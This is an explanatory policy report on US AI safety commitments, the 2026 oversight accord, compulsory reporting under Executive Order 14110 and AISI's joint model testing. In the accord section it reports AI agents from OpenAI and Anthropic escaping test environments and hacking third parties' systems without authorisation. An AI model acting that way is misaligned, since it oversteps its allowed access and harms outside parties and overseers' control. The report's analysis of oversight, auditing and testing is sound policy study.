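| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports its model's capabilities | 16 |
| It reports uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| It red-teams for all the listed risks | 2 |
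| It shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team real authority or resources | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

The companies did best where keeping the promise was also good for business. Every one of them described what its model could do, which also serves as marketing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2026 that "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The scores suggest that customers reward the visible parts of safety rather than safety as a whole, so promises may still need enforcement.

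Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero. The average for marking AI-made content was 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed without doing anything. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%.

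On pre-release testing, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming across all the listed risks. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing non-public information with government, because each had signed a testing agreement with AISI. So the two companies that had gone furthest with voluntary testing were doing most of what a government would want, and the other 14 had not shown that they were.

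The study measures what the companies disclosed, not what they did. A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, and the companies had agreed to publish such evidence only under the sixth promise. This matters most for security, where a company may have good reasons for not describing its defences. A low score for weight protection could mean that a company's defences are weak or that it keeps them private. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

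The scores can also overstate a company's performance, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A point for red-teaming shows that testing took place, but not that the testing was good or that anyone changed the model afterwards.

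The study also does not show whether the promises changed anything. The leading companies were already testing their models in early 2023, and might have done as much without the White House commitments. The average of 53% is therefore hard to judge. It rules out the most optimistic view, that famous companies will more or less keep public promises without enforcement, but it is compatible with real effort by the few developers whose models posed the largest risks.

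Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define precisely what counts as keeping them, suit each signatory's business and let the public verify whether they are kept. Governments got another chance to follow this advice in 2026.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The second set of promises followed a summer of reported AI security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic alone reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered third parties' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September found that 73% of respondents worried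 that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for all AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later official statements list as SpaceX. Musk's company was a useful addition because it had not signed any of the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

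Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" set up four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the model itself;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
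3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The idea resembles how a bank manages financial risk, where one group runs the controls, a second checks the first, an outside firm checks both, and directors are responsible for the whole. The second and fourth layers address a weakness that the 2023 promises did not, by giving someone with authority the job of asking what happened to the findings.

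Basu describes the accord as a single page of deliberately light terms, and Mascellino counts a second page for the signatures. It created no new regulatory requirement, and Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

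Those present did not all agree on what they had signed. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought he was treating the job as done. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used almost the same words. Amodei's view is consistent with the text, which acknowledges that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

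Outside reactions to the accord were divided. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was broadly favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw it as in many ways a positive step and a path to an industry standard for self-regulation, though some questions about the governance of frontier AI remained open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the whole approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. The accord also drew an objection in the Senate the same day.

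As Pascal points out, the harder problem is that the accord gives each company better information about its own models without changing what it gains by releasing first. If a board committee learns in November that a model needs three more months of work, and a rival is releasing in December, the accord leaves the decision to the directors, who owe their duties to the company.

### The deadlines

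The accord had no dates at first. The White House task force responsible for it adopted a charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December the task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on a timetable, which the White House published that evening.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, in the White House's words, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

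Dates make a promise easier to check, and the first three are close enough that outsiders will soon know whether the companies met them. The sequence is a little odd, though, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit, and its directors may meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due. Stan points out that the timetable does not say when the auditors must finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone having finished assessing even one model.

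The quality of the auditors is another open question. In financial auditing, professional standards and a regulator limit what an auditor can overlook for a paying client. AI auditing has much less oversight of this kind. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the arrangement a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work. Her question is still a good one, because companies that hire, pay and can replace their own auditors have an incentive to choose lenient ones.

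### The two pledges compared

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the industry frontier, or, from September 2023, than the company's own best model | Frontier models that the signatories train and deploy |
| Who tests | The company and outside experts it chooses | The company, with an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator checking its controls |
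| Who sees the results | The company; the public, through published reports; other companies and governments, through information-sharing | The company's managers, auditors and board committee |
| Who checks that the company kept its word | Nobody in particular | The auditor and the board committee; the task force meets the signatories |
| What follows a breach | No penalty | No penalty |
| Deadlines | None; the companies said they would start immediately | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

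The accord is stronger than the 2023 promises on checks inside the company, but weaker on testing before release, which was central to those promises. Its first layer covers monitoring during training and deployment. A sensible company would include a round of tests between the two, but no layer requires it to finish them before releasing a model. A separate executive order, from June 2026, covers early government access to some unreleased models.

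The accord is also weaker than the 2023 commitments on public verification, the third of the study's recommendations. Its four layers send reports up to the board, but none of them requires the company to publish anything or tell the government what it found. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments because companies had published a good deal of material, some of it to fulfil the sixth promise. Someone who tried to score the accord the same way could probably establish that six companies had hired auditors, but might never learn what the auditors said.

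Neither pledge carries a penalty of its own, so a company that breaks one loses only its reputation and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. Ordinary law might still apply in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public claim about safety testing might count as deception. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noted that he left out the commission.

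Goodwill in Washington is a real incentive while the president cares about the accord, but it is unpredictable because the official who would have to express displeasure may have other reasons to stay friendly. The Straits Times reported that some of the biggest individual gifts in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, gave $25 million together with his wife. There is no evidence that the donations bought leniency, but a scheme with a named enforcer and a fixed penalty would give less reason to suspect it.

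### The dismissals at OpenAI

Ten days after the signing, a dispute at OpenAI showed how much outside evaluation depends on the company being evaluated. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

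The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak tied his dismissal to METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates frontier models. He said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

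The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something without permission, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more readily against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without knowing what the researchers disclosed.

OpenAI had faced a related complaint on the day of the accord, when the New York Times, as summarised by both Basu and Duball, reported that its executives had disregarded internal security warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Although OpenAI got the highest score in the 2025 study, it missed five indicators, including the one for empowering trust and safety teams. This doesn't establish why the company fired the three researchers, but it makes their fear of a chilling effect harder to dismiss.

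The dispute matters for the accord because the accord's third layer relies on people like Korbak. An external evaluator sees the model versions, logs and internal results that a company chooses to provide, and it often learns what to ask for by talking to staff. Employees who think they might lose their jobs for speaking frankly will say less, and the evaluator may not realise what it is missing. A company also has legitimate secrets, including unfixed security flaws, so it can't let every employee decide what to hand over. Under a voluntary scheme, the company alone decides what to share, and the accord's signatories have not said what they will share with the auditors they are due to hire by the end of December.

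## The case for compulsory reporting under the 2023 executive order

A company that shares its test results voluntarily can also stop sharing them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, took some of that choice away from the largest developers. Three months earlier, in the first White House commitments, companies had promised to test their models and protect their weights. The order only required them to tell the government what they were doing about both, so Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) overstates its effect by describing it as codifying the commitments.

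### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, which the Federal Register printed in full, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters. These clusters are groups of linked machines that can work together on one training run.

The duty applied to any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. Such a company had to report, "on an ongoing basis":

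1. its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
3. how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Cluster owners, who could be companies, universities or individuals, had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

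The order set out two stages for reporting red-team results. Until NIST wrote guidelines for red-teaming, which it had 270 days to do, companies would report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy itself. After that, they would report results from tests based on the guidelines. The wording for the later stage comes closer to assuming that tests will happen, but section 4.2 never required a particular test, set a minimum score, or linked the reports to a release date. A company could find that its model helped amateurs make a pathogen, tell Commerce, and release the model the next day without breaching the order.

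Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that might be useful for hacking. According to *House Document 118-75*, Biden's notice to Congress, this part responded to an existing national emergency over foreign hacking. It relied on emergency economic powers, so the legal dispute over the rest of section 4.2 did not affect it.

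### The thresholds and how to calculate them

Until Commerce set better technical conditions, the reporting duty depended on amounts of computing:

- more than 10^26 operations to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA;
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster whose machines shared one data centre and were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

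A developer can estimate its training total from two numbers. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. This comes to six operations per parameter per token:

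training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the total is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25. That is 38% of the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. A model of the same size would have crossed the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens.

A cluster that just meets the reporting threshold could perform 10^26 operations, enough to make a model reportable, in about 11.6 days at its full rate. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it the same job would take about 29 days. A developer with a cluster a tenth as fast could train a reportable model in about four months at full rate, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

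The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. The same cluster at full rate would pass it in about 17 minutes.

### The legal basis and the first survey

The president can order companies to hand over information only if a law allows it, and Biden used the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

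The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had already used section 705 to survey industries that matter to the military. It had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024). These surveys were usually done once and ended in a report, whereas Biden's order called for information indefinitely.

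On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the bureau sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In a fact sheet of 29 January, archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House announced that agencies had used the act to "compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

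A single survey soon goes out of date. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent reporting system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described it as mandatory for the world's leading developers and cloud providers. The full text, in the Federal Register (2024), changed several of the order's technical conditions.

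| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, ignoring the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros |
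| Links within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second, inside one data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no mention of a single data centre |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |

Requiring faster links would have excluded some clusters, but dropping the single-data-centre requirement would have brought in others, because a company can connect machines at several sites. Neither text specified the numerical precision at which to count operations. Chips perform more operations per second at lower precision, so the owners of two identical clusters could have reached different conclusions about whether they had to report.

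For example, a company planning in March to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August would have had to email the bureau by 15 April. The bureau would then have sent it questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven more days for any follow-up questions. The questions had to cover training, weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security, but the bureau could ask about anything else it thought relevant.

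In April this company would have had no test results to send, because the model wouldn't have existed yet. It would have reported them in a later quarter, possibly after the model was on sale. Once it had no more large runs or clusters to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting to the bureau.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies passed the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly two months' work for one person.

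The companies asked for fairly modest changes. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of every quarter, with more time to answer questions and better protection for the answers. OpenAI asked the bureau to ask only standardised questions about national security and to limit its use of the information. Neither objected to compulsory reporting as such. Both had already promised to share similar information, so a rule that also applied to their rivals would have added little to their burden.

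### Why supporters wanted compulsory reports

The basic argument is that the government should know what companies are building. A developer may train a model in private and use it internally for months before releasing it, and officials can't ask about a model they have never heard of. With advance notice of large training runs, they would have known which companies to watch, and roughly when.

Bullock adds that companies under a voluntary scheme choose what to share and when. The proposed rule would have let the bureau choose the questions, with possible civil and criminal penalties for refusing to answer. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with giving the government non-public information, which partly supports Bullock. But answers to the Commerce survey were confidential, so other companies may have been reporting to the bureau without the researchers knowing.

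Officials would also have learned to interpret the reports. Someone who has never seen the results of a biological red-team test will struggle to tell whether a score is alarming, but will probably improve after seeing a dozen. Bullock thinks this experience is valuable because most of the more ambitious schemes for regulating AI would require it. A licensing agency, for instance, would have had to make such judgements from its first day. Under a reporting requirement, officials could have made their early mistakes without delaying a release.

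Biden could also act without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the Defense Production Act as among the most promising existing laws for overseeing advanced AI, although it also says a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

One serious weakness of compulsory reporting was that Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to act on what it learned. If a company had reported a dangerous result in 2024, officials would have had to persuade it to delay the release or find another law that let them intervene. Such intervention is possible, as the export controls on Anthropic's models later showed, but it is slow in an emergency.

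The reporting duty also gave companies an incentive to test lightly, since thorough testing might have produced alarming results that they would have had to report to the government. This is the best argument for requiring the tests as well as the reports.

### Whether Biden stretched a wartime law

Much of the opposition concerned the order's use of the Defense Production Act. In March 2024, Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, sent a House subcommittee a letter, *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act* (Schmidt and Kimbrell, 2024). They argued that the act lets presidents plan industry centrally with too few checks, and that presidents had abused it for purposes unrelated to defence, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*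 quotes Phil Gramm, a former Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, calling the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law".

Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on information technology, held a hearing on the order that month. In the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she objects that developers would have to tell the government if they were even considering building a new system, and calls this a dangerous precedent. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

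Ashley Mehra set out the legal case in detail in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Section 705 lets the president collect information only to administer the act.
2. The act exists to make sure that goods and services the country needs for its defence are available. Past presidents used it for things like an oil pipeline, rare minerals and ventilators.
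3. AI is not in short supply, and Biden's order was concerned with harms like bias and job losses, which have little to do with defence.
4. Courts should therefore doubt that Congress authorised the reporting duty. They might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance.

Bullock replies that section 705 is broadly written and that the act doesn't require surveys to be one-off or to concern military production. Presidents of both parties have also used the act for non-military purposes for decades, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis. Roll Call similarly points out that President Trump used it during the pandemic to control exports of medical goods. These precedents don't settle much, because the earlier uses may not have been lawful either.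 Mehra thinks that both Trump and Biden went too far, Trump by using the act to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden by using it to speed up the production of baby formula.

The third step is the weakest part of her argument, because the reporting duty is more closely linked to defence than she allows. Mehra takes the duty's aims from the order's opening sections, which do discuss bias and jobs, but Section 4.2 itself refers to the availability of reliable AI for national defence and critical infrastructure. The proposed rule gave a defence reason for each type of question. Arms manufacturers were building AI into aircraft and tanks, for example, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. Some of this reads like a justification that lawyers wrote after the decision, since the order's drafters were plainly worried about more than the supply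 of AI to arms manufacturers.

Mehra also accepts that a president could use the act to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, or even evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses, provided he was responding to specific foreign threats. An order to evaluate models would be more intrusive than anything in section 4.2. She and Bullock therefore disagree mainly about how closely the questions must relate to an identifiable threat. Bullock has the stronger argument on the text of the law, but courts have become more suspicious of broad claims of presidential power and might have sided with Mehra.

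The worry about precedent looks more justified now than it did in 2024. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains that Biden had used the act's information-gathering powers, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use its power to force companies to accept contracts. Rozenshtein calls this "an enormous escalation" and notes that Republicans had criticised even the reporting duty as overreach. He also thinks Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't apply to AI at all.

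Hegseth could have made the same threat without Biden's example, because the wording of the Defense Production Act would have been the same. Still, anyone who thought in 2023 that the reporting duty was harmless should probably have given more thought to what a later administration might do with the law. Lawfare has since considered whether a president could use existing law to make companies submit models for vetting. It looked at three statutes and quickly dismissed all but the Defense Production Act.

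### Trade secrets

The reports would have contained information that competitors and foreign governments would want. At the March 2024 hearing, Mace said the order made companies share their "crown jewel secrets" with a department that had failed to protect its own secretary's email from hackers the year before. She asked Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, whether Commerce could keep such data from China. He said no, according to R Street's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*.

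Mace exaggerated the demand. She described daily sharing, but the order set no such schedule and the later proposal was for quarterly reports. Section 4.2 required companies to report who held a model's weights and how the weights were protected, but it did not require them to hand over the weights. Still, a description of a company's defences would be useful to a thief, and a red-team report may explain exactly how to get round a model's safeguards.

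Section 705 prohibits officials from publishing the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. This protects companies against disclosure by officials who follow the rules, but not against hackers. Commerce acknowledged in the proposed rule that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The rule would have required companies to email their quarterly notices, a poor choice given Mace's example, and then to submit detailed answers in whatever form the bureau prescribed.

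This is a good reason to spend money on security before collecting anything, but a weaker reason not to collect the information at all, because the federal government already holds weapons designs and other secrets that foreign spies want at least as much.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

Computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do. The law firm Jenner & Block calls it a "proxy" in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* and notes that the Biden administration used a computing threshold again in its later export rule for chips and model weights. Mehra criticizes the thresholds more harshly, arguing that they are artificial and would slow American developers in a race with China.

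The compute threshold can capture harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather would have to report it. Missing a dangerous model is more worrying. A small model, for instance, can learn a good deal from a larger model's answers. The 405-billion-parameter model in the example above would have gone unreported regardless of its capabilities.

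In September 2024 the Commerce Department said that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Officials therefore learned much more from the reporting requirement about companies' plans than about the models people were already using. A company could discover a serious danger in a model already on sale without having to report it to the government. The White House commitments had a similar gap.

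Supporters reasonably reply that nobody has a better measure that works before training. The order also required Commerce to update the conditions regularly, and its much lower threshold for biological models shows that its drafters knew computing power was not the same as danger.

How accurate a threshold needs to be also depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. A company that crosses it unnecessarily loses some staff time under a reporting duty, but might lose months of sales under licensing. Computing power seems accurate enough to decide who must report, at least for a few years. But Commerce could not have fixed the problem of missed models simply by lowering the threshold, because that would have brought in smaller developers, for whom the paperwork is a much bigger burden.

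### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 executive actions of the Biden administration. It gives no reason specific to AI. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism".

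The order's instruction to Commerce to require reports lapsed that day, along with its thresholds and its instruction to write rules for cloud companies. Commerce had not finished the proposed reporting rule. Public comments had closed on 11 October, and Bullock had expected some amended version to take effect soon unless the next administration scrapped it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the rule as not finalised that November, and there is no sign that Commerce finalised it later. The rule is also missing from the government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists the regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, although an abandoned proposal might not appear there anyway.

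The quarterly reports therefore never began. The compulsory duty mainly produced the January 2024 survey, and because the answers are confidential, outsiders can't judge whether officials learned anything useful from them. This makes it hard to say whether compulsory reporting works. Neither the supporters' claim that the information would improve decisions nor the critics' claim that it would leak has been shown to be true.

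The revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under the order. It directed two White House officials to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. AISI, the testing institute inside NIST, continued to operate. In March 2025, Trump told the House Speaker that the national emergency over foreign hacking, which the cloud provisions had relied on, remained in effect.

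Section 705 of the Defense Production Act did not depend on Biden's order, so a later president could have used it to require similar reports. Trump has not done so, though some states have since passed their own reporting laws. Trump's June 2026 order gives agencies some tasks similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it relies on voluntary oversight of advanced models.

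## The case for government testing by agreement through the AI Safety Institute

Under Executive Order 14110, officials could only learn what companies had found in their own tests, while the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) let officials run tests themselves if the companies agreed. AISI could not order a company to hand over a model or fine one that refused. The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed the order, and put it inside NIST. MeriTalk lists its initial jobs as research on measuring AI safety, evaluations of models, and guidelines on reducing risks and detecting AI-made content.

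### Why supporters wanted a tester without powers

One argument was that measurement has to come before rules. Congress could forbid the release of any model that greatly helps an amateur make a pathogen, but nobody could enforce the law without a way to measure that help. NIST was a natural place to develop one because it had been writing measurement standards for other industries for more than 120 years. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, more than 45 technology companies and advocacy groups warned the Senate in July 2024 that without a body to do this work, the United States might cede leadership to other countries already developing tests and standards.

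Companies may also share more with a body that cannot punish them. Suppose a developer finds that its new model will write working malware if someone asks in the right way. Showing this to a regulator could start an investigation, whereas showing it to AISI could only produce advice. There is a little evidence that this matters. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only signatories of the 2023 commitments that got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and they got it by signing agreements with AISI. But AISI could not punish the other 14 signatories either, and none of them could show a similar agreement.

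The government also has knowledge that companies lack. If a model gives a plausible answer about nuclear weapons design, most of the people who can tell whether it is right work for the government and may not discuss it with a software company. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), a clause-by-clause analysis of two bills by a group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that a government tester could bring expertise that companies are unlikely to have in-house. A government tester would also avoid the conflict of interest that a company faces when it tests its own product.

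The arguments from candour and expertise partly conflict. One of the bills would have let only the institute and the company see the company's confidential material. This might have reassured the company, but it would also have kept the material from weapons experts elsewhere in government, so the Future of Life Institute wanted an exception for agencies such as the Defense Department. The other bill would have barred federal and state governments from regulating a company on the basis of information it gave NIST. If a company had revealed a serious danger, officials might have been unable to use the best evidence for a rule against it.

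### Exit, advice and a $10 million budget

One objection to testing by agreement is that a company can stop cooperating at any time, and companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. The Future of Life Institute thought that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what any such body could achieve. The tester also has no authority over releases, so a company could ignore its warnings.

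The institute's funding was also disputed. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill that authorised $10 million for its work in fiscal year 2025. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, said this matched the 2024 level and that he did not want to "hand over a blank check", according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill significantly underfunded the work at an agency already short of resources. Her colleague Haley Stevens pointed out that Britain and Canada were spending far more on their institutes.

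At the same meeting the committee authorised $430 million a year for a national programme of AI research resources, 43 times as much. Congress would still have had to appropriate the $10 million before it could be spent. That April the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and other groups had organised a letter from more than 80 organisations asking Congress to fund NIST's full request for AI work.

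A budget of this size can pay for some useful tests of a few models a year. It would probably not cover many of the studies that AISI considered more informative, such as laboratory trials that measure how much an AI model helps people do practical biology.

### The August 2024 agreements

AISI had no formal access to the leading companies' models until 29 August 2024. That day NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. Under each of them:

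- AISI would get access to the company's major new models before and after public release;
- AISI and the company would do joint research on how to evaluate abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks;
- AISI planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) that the companies signed them while California's legislature was preparing to vote on a broad AI bill. A company facing a possible state mandate has an incentive to show that voluntary testing works. This may have influenced the timing, but access is just as useful whatever the motive.

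NIST published only a summary of the memoranda, so outsiders don't know what counted as a "major" new model, how many days of access AISI would get, whether it could insist on a version without safeguards, or whether a company could object to a result being published. These details matter because a tester with three days and a heavily filtered model will find much less than one with two months and an unfiltered version.

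### Two joint tests with the British institute

AISI published two evaluations before the end of 2024, both with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, now called the UK AI Security Institute). The first covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Both models are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest.

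The two institutes ran separate tests and compared notes. For many of the tests they turned the model into an agent, as US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their technical report on Sonnet:

1. The testers' software sends the model a task, a list of tools and a record of what it has done so far.
2. The model proposes a command.
3. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual machine and sends back the output.
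4. The cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps.

Staff first tried this on practice tasks, fixed any faults that were holding the model back, and then ran the full set. They also gave the models written questions and had experts watch the models work.

The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, a measure called Pass@10. This is reasonable because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

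To test AI development, AISI asked the models to improve nine machine-learning programs, including one that identifies sea creatures in photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting program, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The table shows the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
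| Publication of results | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Domains | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
| Comparison models | The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o |
| 40 public hacking challenges (AISI) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert (UK) | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
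| Hacking tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning programs (AISI) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The comparison models were meant to show how much the new model added. If people had been using a model with the same abilities for months without disaster, another one was probably not a large new danger.

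### What the testers found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The upgrade made only a modest difference to hacking. The British scheme defines an "apprentice" as someone with one to three years of professional experience. There were only 14 tasks at that level, so the gap between 36% and 29% was a single task. Every model failed the three tasks at higher levels. The British testers also gave Sonnet hints on some tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it needed.

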